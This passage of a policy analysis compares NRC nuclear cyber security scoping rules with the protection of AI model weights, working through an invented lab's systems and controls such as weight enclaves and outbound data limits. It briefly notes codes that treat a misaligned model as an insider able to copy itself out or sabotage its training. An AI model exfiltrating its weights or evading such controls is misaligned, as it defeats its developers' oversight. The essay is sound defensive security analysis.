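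If a plant's analysis stops at the facility level, the licensee never applies this test, and its list of protected devices could be very short or empty. The licensee would still train its staff, manage cyber risks, check proposed changes, review its plan and keep records. NRC guidance is inconsistent about what else the licensee should do. One passage of DG-5103 limits the plan to documenting the risk analysis, while another also calls for supply chain controls for the design features that make an attack harmless.

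Another problem is that the glossary defines a "critical system" as one that performs or is associated with a safety, security or emergency preparedness function, without mentioning either consequence. A team that followed this definition would produce a list close to the one under § 73.54. The main text is clearly meant to produce a narrower list, so the NRC should correct the definition before it issues the final guide.

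### The June 2026 proposal

Section 73.110 applied only to Part 53 licensees when NRC (2026) published its proposed rule, "Modernizing Security Requirements", on 26 June. The proposal would also let new applicants under Parts 50 and 52 choose Section 73.110. It was probably still pending in late October.

It is less clear whether operating plants could switch. The explanation accompanying the proposal offers the choice to new applicants, but the proposed § 73.55(b)(7) requires each licensee to have a programme under § 73.54 or § 73.110. DG-5103 also applies to both existing licence holders and applicants. An operator would have reason to test whether this wording allows a switch if it expected a consequence analysis to take many of its devices out of scope.

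The proposal would not change the scope for plants that stay with § 73.54. The four groups of functions in paragraph (a)(1) and the three kinds of harm in (a)(2) would keep their wording, including "associated with". The proposal would change the assurance standard and some of the arrangements for running the cyber programme. The NRC would delete the requirement that the cyber programme form part of the physical protection programme, and would make cyber security reviews independent of physical security reviews. Licensees would decide how often to conduct cyber security reviews based on the importance of each part of the programme.

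The agency also wants to include cyber incident reports in its ordinary safety and security notifications. No licensee has ever made a report under the separate cyber rule, § 73.77. Licensees have used the ordinary channels instead, so the lack of reports under that rule is weak evidence that plants have had no incidents.

### Plants with no achievable target sets

The proposal would make larger changes to physical protection. Under the proposed § 73.55(f), a target set (the equipment and operator actions that attackers would have to defeat) is "achievable" if it meets all of these conditions:

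- attackers within the design basis threat could destroy or disable it;
- once the attackers could no longer interfere, the plant could not repair the situation in time to prevent a release above the dose limits;
- its loss would irreversibly lead to a dose above those limits.

A plant might have no achievable target sets because its reactor is small or cools itself passively. If it can show this without relying on guards, alarms, operator action or other active measures, it would be exempt from the rest of § 73.55. If it does rely on such measures, it must keep a physical protection programme, but can limit it to making sure those measures work. A plant with achievable target sets must meet the section in full.

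The exemption does not extend to cyber security. The proposed text requires an exempt plant to implement § 73.54 and § 73.110 "as applicable", which presumably means whichever of the two it has chosen. A plant that chose § 73.54 would have to protect digital assets associated with safety functions, even though no attack within the design basis threat could cause a dose above the limits. Under § 73.110, that fact would provide most of the argument for a minimal programme, because § 73.110 uses the same dose limits as the exemption.

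The exemption might also weaken the security test in § 73.110. DG-5103 applies that test to digital assets needed to meet § 73.55, and an exempt plant would have few duties left under that section. The guide still calls for licensees to protect the security functions that other rules require for nuclear material. A reactor whose fuel could be a target for theft should therefore keep its cameras and alarms on the list of protected assets, though the proposal would be safer if the rule itself stated this explicitly.

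Some applicants may still prefer § 73.54. A large water-cooled reactor probably could exceed the dose limits if enough equipment failed, so its owner might do a lot of analysis and remove few devices from scope. The industry also has screening forms and ready-made assessments for § 73.54 that it has used for years. DG-5103 allows a licensee that has not done the facility and function analyses to follow the § 73.54 requirements instead.

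### Fewer controls in RG 5.71

NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) lists the guidance released with the proposal, including DG-5085, the draft Revision 2 of RG 5.71. Besides the 19 percent cut in controls, the draft would let licensees take credit for good cyber security practices they already use that are not in the guide.

DG-5085 does not appear to change how plants identify assets. The NRC's account of the revision mentions no such change, and DG-5103's glossary takes its broad definition of a critical system from DG-5085. An operating plant would probably keep the same list of assets but do less work on each one. A 19 percent cut to the 138 controls that Idaho researchers counted in approved plans would remove about 26. A plant whose plan follows NEI 08-09 would have to revise the plan before dropping any of them.

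### Arguments for and against

The case for § 73.110 is strongest for reactors that cannot release much radiation. Using the functions in § 73.54 as a shortcut made sense at large water-cooled plants, where losing a safety function could eventually melt the core. At a small reactor that cools itself, the same shortcut would require protecting devices that no attacker could use to hurt the public.

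Section 73.110 also gives designers an incentive to remove a danger altogether. A company that replaces a digital safeguard with a mechanical one can avoid years of security work, and the change is much cheaper to make during design than in a finished plant. The staff's draft for fuel plants offered less incentive, because the company would have had to keep its security programme anyway.

Supporters have mostly defended the security package as a whole. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in the NRC (2026) announcement that it would focus on credible risks and remove unnecessary burdens without compromising security. McGuire, summarising the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's comment, called the approach a responsible one for advanced reactors and said it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Neither statement includes a specific argument for the cyber provisions.

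The main public criticism, a statement by the Union of Concerned Scientists, is just as general and does not mention cyber security. The group objected that plants could dismiss their armed responders and depend on local police, who have other duties and might arrive late. It also pointed to the recent abolition of the NRC office responsible for security and incident response. But it welcomed stronger protection against theft of some of the more highly enriched fuels that many small reactors would use.

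However, one of the group's objections also applies to cyber security. The group complained that security forces would no longer have to prevent severe damage, or a release larger than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, as long as doses stayed within the limits. Section 73.110 uses the same kind of limit to decide which safety equipment needs protection from cyber attack, so if the limit is too high for physical security, it would also be too high for this purpose.

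Other weaknesses are specific to the cyber rule. A mistake in the facility analysis under § 73.110 could leave out nearly all of a plant's digital devices, whereas a screening mistake under § 73.54 usually leaves out one device or one type of device. The facility analysis will also often concern a new design with little or no operating history. The NRC's review before licensing reduces the risk of a mistake, but the reviewers will have no more operating experience to draw on than the applicant.

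DG-5103 also lets the team analyse cyber attacks without assuming that the attackers tamper with analogue safeguards or blow up passive structures at the same time. The team could therefore miss a serious weakness at a plant that depends on such features to make cyber attacks harmless, since the design basis threat includes both physical and cyber attacks. The proposed § 73.55 partly addresses this gap by requiring licensees to consider cyber attacks when they identify target sets. Each analysis would need to take account of the other's results, but a company could easily give them to separate teams.

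Finally, § 73.110 does not count lost electricity as a consequence. DG-5103 includes balance-of-plant equipment in the risk assessment up to the plant's first connection with the grid, and suggests consulting the Bright-Line Survey of 2010 to find that boundary. But under the dose test, a turbine controller would need no protection if compromising it could only shut down a passively safe reactor. If a company built many identical reactors with the same controller, an attacker might be able to shut them all down at once without exposing anyone to radiation. FERC and NERC accepted NRC control of balance-of-plant equipment in 2010 on the understanding that the NRC's rule would protect it, and they may want to revisit that arrangement for plants that choose § 73.110.

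## Applying these tests to the systems around AI model weights

Companies that build AI models have a scoping problem much like a nuclear licensee's. They must decide which systems around a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) need the strictest protection. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five levels of security for weights, and later work has built on that scale.

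The servers that hold the weights are easy to identify. Weight-adjacent systems, such as a company's login system, are harder to classify. They do not store the weights, but an attacker who compromised one might be able to reach, copy or alter them.

### What laws and standards ask developers to protect

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, has the narrowest wording. It requires developers to publish a framework describing how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties", according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. This wording covers insiders but does not specify particular attackers or any systems around the weights.

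The law also defines a "critical safety incident". According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill (2025), unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or theft, counts as one in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. A thief may use a stolen model undetected for years, so the developer may never learn whether the theft met this condition.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the surrounding systems in more detail. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission could enforce the duties it covers from 2 August 2026.

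Signatories to the code, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, agree to keep a registry of every device and location where they store an unreleased model's parameters. They also agree to review any software interface with access to the parameters, and to run background checks on people who might gain access to the parameters or to "systems that manage the access to such parameters". That last phrase would cover a login system, but it appears only in the measure on background checks. General measures such as multi-factor login apply across the company's network, but a signatory could follow the code without listing the systems around its model weights.

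Each signatory to the code chooses which attackers it intends to resist. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, and the choice must take account of what the model can do. The code treats models as possible insiders and requires measures to stop a model from copying itself to outside systems or sabotaging its own training. It exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, presumably because stealing it would gain an attacker little.

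Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives a fairly detailed account of the scope of the security standard the company applied when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard protects the model's weights, but the company considered attacks that begin at employees' laptops, software suppliers, offices and cloud services. It added more than 100 controls, and partners that host its models must have equivalent ones. The standard covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, as well as untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups, but not attacks by states that target the company specifically.

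The standard also excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic made this exclusion on 14 May 2025, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). Before then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Under this definition, the more systems count as processing the weights, the more employees fall outside the threats the standard covers. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, a longer asset list means checks on more people. Anthropic does require a second person's approval for anyone who needs access to the weights, but the standard does not guarantee that such controls will stop these insiders.

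Anthropic rewrote the policy behind the standard in February 2026, and its detailed safety goals now appear in a separate roadmap. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the roadmap contains "public goals" rather than commitments. The 2025 report is therefore better evidence of what the company protected in 2025 than of what it is now committed to protecting.

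The most demanding scope is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies. The standard is meant to resist an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. It protects the models that each organisation designates as "covered models", their inputs and outputs, and research and software that could help a rival build similar models.

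The draft places systems with direct access to the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of a larger network that has no outside connections. Developers train, fine-tune and run covered models there, and study their internal workings. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so it is not a full list of controls. It counts a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as a kind of insider, but contains no measures specific to that threat.

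A scope limited to weights leaves out the ideas used to produce them. In a follow-up to the 2024 report, RAND proposed five security levels for "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. A company can keep its weights in a few places, but these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

Small differences in wording matter even for weights. A RAND list of controls includes vulnerability scans on "systems managing model weights". That phrase may or may not cover a login system, which manages access to the weights but does not process or have direct access to them.

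### Twelve systems at an invented lab

The following lab is invented. The example illustrates how the nuclear tests work and is not advice about what a real company should protect.

The lab has one unreleased model, whose weights take up two terabytes in a single data centre. The lab's storage servers hold only encrypted copies. A key management system releases the decryption key to approved servers, including the inference servers that run the model to answer requests. Approved servers check a signed digital fingerprint of the weights before loading them. A build pipeline turns the lab's code into finished software and signs it, and the servers run only signed software.

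Researchers open sessions on the servers from their laptops after a colleague approves the request. The researcher and the colleague log in through the same identity provider. A scheduler assigns training jobs, including jobs that change the weights. AI agents hold credentials that let them submit such jobs without anyone's approval. At the data centre, guards check identity documents as well as badges. An outside evaluator repeats the lab's main safety tests. Payroll sends a list of current employees to the identity provider, which opens basic accounts with no access to the weights.

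The lab applies four tests:

- **Association.** Section 73.54 covers systems "associated with" protected functions, and support systems whose compromise would harm one. Here the functions are storing, training, running and testing the model, and controlling who can reach its weights.
- **Nexus.** The NRC staff's 2010 test for balance-of-plant equipment was any direct or indirect effect on reactivity. Here it is any such effect on who or what can read or change the weights.
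- **Direct or indirect.** NEI 13-10 grades assets already on the list, partly by whether staff could detect and offset a compromise before it did harm. The lab grades the systems that the association test has listed.
- **Consequence with alternate means.** The draft rule for fuel plants would have protected a device only if its compromise would lead to a named harm that no other protected safeguard prevented. The lab names two harms: an outsider obtains a usable copy of the weights, or somebody alters them without the lab noticing.

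| System | Association | Nexus | Direct or indirect | Consequence with alternate means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | Yes | Yes | Direct | Off the list |
| Inference servers | Yes | Yes | Direct | Vital |
| Training scheduler | Yes | Yes | Direct | Vital |
| Key management | Yes | Yes | Direct | Vital |
| Identity provider | Yes | Yes | Direct | Vital |
| Software build pipeline | Yes | Yes | Direct | Vital |
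| Researcher laptops | Yes | Yes | Direct | Vital |
| Evaluation tools | Yes | Arguable | Indirect | Off the list |
| AI agents holding credentials | Yes | Yes | Direct | Vital |
| Badge system | Yes | Yes | Indirect | Off the list |
| Cooling controls | Yes | No | Indirect | Off the list |
| Payroll | No | Yes | Not graded | Off the list |

Seven systems get the strictest result under every test. Of these, only the inference servers hold the weights. The build pipeline determines what software runs next to the decrypted weights, though it would be easy to overlook because it looks like an ordinary office tool. The identity provider stays on the list even though a colleague must approve each session, because the user and the colleague both log in through it.

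The two tests give different results for weight storage. The consequence test takes it off the list, because an attacker who took over a storage server would get only encrypted files, and the other servers would not load an altered one. Under NEI 13-10 it stays classified as direct, because the server itself performs a protected function and an attacker could finish copying before anyone reacted. The lab should probably keep it on the list. The laboratory sample that backed up the uranium gauge only had to be accurate at the time, but once an encrypted copy of the weights has left the building, the key has to stay secret for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

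The cooling controls are associated with training because the servers cannot work without them, and they are indirect because temperature alarms give staff time to respond. Overheating can stop a server, but it does not give anyone a copy of the weights, so the controls are out of scope under the other two tests. Cooling is one of the most important functions at a reactor, but losing it here would mainly delay the lab's work. The controls would be in scope if they shared a network with the servers, because someone could then reach the servers through them.

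Payroll is in scope only under the nexus test, because its records affect who has an account. The link is weak, since an attacker would also need somebody to grant that account access to the weights. Payroll records might also help someone find employees to bribe or coerce, and Lyman warned of a similar risk from administrative systems at nuclear plants. If "indirectly" has no limit, the nexus test could cover most of the company's office software.

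The evaluation tools are harder to classify. They query the model without accessing its weights, but the lab uses their results to decide how strictly to guard it. A false low score could lead the lab to relax its security. The tools count as indirect because the lab would learn of the error from a repeat test before it changed anything. They come off the consequence list because the outside evaluator provides that repeat test. If the lab dropped the outside evaluator, the tools would go back on the list.

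The badge system affects who can reach the hardware, so it is in scope under both of the broader tests. Because guards also check who enters, the badge system is classed as indirect and then removed from the consequence list. This holds only if the guards have another way to know who is allowed in. If they only look up names in the badge system's database, their checks are not an alternative to it.

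The AI agents get the same treatment as the other important systems under all four tests, but they are hard to place in the nuclear scheme because the NRC has one set of requirements for protecting devices and another for checking the people who use them. An agent is software that uses credentials and chooses what to do with them, so the lab would need to control changes to it as it does for a server and limit its permissions as it does for an employee.

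### Where the comparison fails

Time to respond counts for much less at an AI lab than at a nuclear plant. Plant staff can often still limit the damage after an attack succeeds, but a lab cannot recover a copied file. Over a connection of ten gigabits a second, two terabytes would leave the lab in about 27 minutes, and shutting everything down would protect only what had not yet left. Few systems that can reach the weights should therefore qualify as indirect on the grounds that staff would notice a problem.

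At a plant, the harm people fear most is physical, and it comes from changing what equipment does. For weights, the main harm is loss of confidentiality, and an attacker may only need to read them. A plant uses data diodes to keep commands from coming in, but a lab has at least as much reason to restrict what goes out, since "read-only" access to the weights is enough to steal them. Alteration matters too, and Thiergart and colleagues include integrity and availability among their aims. Still, a list built around equipment that could malfunction would miss much of the problem.

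The lab also has no equivalent of a dose limit, because the harm from stolen weights depends on what the thief does with them. That harm changes over time. Under the EU code's exemption, a model can lose its protected status when somebody else releases a better one for free download, whereas the danger from a reactor does not depend on what other companies build.

Nuclear plants can keep an asset list for years because they change their equipment slowly and review each change first. An AI lab may change its systems every week, so a list that took months to prepare would be out of date by the time it was finished. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic proposed to scan for software automatically and to define new infrastructure in code that its security team would review before use. These methods are a better basis for a lab's list than tracing cables by hand, though the scanning tool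 would also need protection.

The largest difference is that no regulator has set a design basis threat for AI developers or approved a list of the systems they must protect. Signatories of the EU code choose which attackers to defend against, then have to tell the Commission's AI Office what they chose and how their measures meet that goal. Under the draft from Thiergart and colleagues, an organisation designates its own covered models and its security chief certifies its facilities. The draft lists as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

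A developer can therefore shorten its list by assuming a weaker attacker, which a nuclear licensee cannot do. Two companies could apply the same scoping test honestly and protect very different sets of systems, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether the difference came from their engineering or their assumptions about the attacker.

### Letting fewer systems reach the weights

A developer can also redesign its systems so that fewer of them can reach the weights. Anthropic's 2024 plans included research tools that work without direct access to the weights. The EU code calls for limits on how many people can access the weights through unhardened interfaces.

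The Weight Enclaves in the SL5 draft take this furthest. Only tested and signed code runs inside, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. AI-run experiments take place in confined environments elsewhere on the protected network. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so copying the weights out would take too long to be practical even if nobody noticed. Anthropic had already introduced a preliminary limit of this kind in 2025, and found that working out what data normally left its systems also helped it detect attacks.

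At the invented lab, a limit of 100 kilobytes a second would let out roughly 50 pages of plain text every second. Copying two terabytes at that rate would take about 231 days, which gives staff time to respond that they lacked in the first version of the lab. But the limit works only if the model's useful output is much smaller than its weights, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. If the lab sold the model to the public and needed to send 50 megabytes a second, the same copy would take about 11 hours.

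An enclave would change the list of vital systems, which need the strictest protection. Laptops and AI agents would come off the list because they would send requests to the model and receive answers without opening sessions on the servers or starting jobs that change the weights. They would still need ordinary protection. If the enclave had its own small login system, the company-wide identity provider could come off too, and payroll would lose its remote connection to the weights. The new login system and the device that limits outgoing data would be added.

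Some systems would stay on the list under any design. Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference that running a model requires direct access to the values of its weights, so the inference servers must handle the weights in usable form. Better chips could reduce how much of each server the lab has to trust, by keeping decrypted weights in an enclave, an area of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial chips still fall short of this and that manufacturers need years to add such features. The key management system and the build pipeline also stay on the list, because the enclave depends on both.

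Under these restrictions, researchers would lose the freedom to try code directly on the weights. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the limit has to be made on encrypted physical media. These requirements might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. A limit on outgoing data also does little to protect algorithmic insights, because an important idea may fit on a page.

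Redesign has a clear advantage over a longer asset list when systems change every week, because a lab can add a research tool outside the enclave without proving that the tool is harmless, as long as the boundary holds. Somebody still has to decide where that boundary goes. The SL5 draft does not specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how far to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression that protected areas share. The cooling controls, which seemed to be one of the easier systems to exclude at the invented lab, might therefore have to go back on the list.
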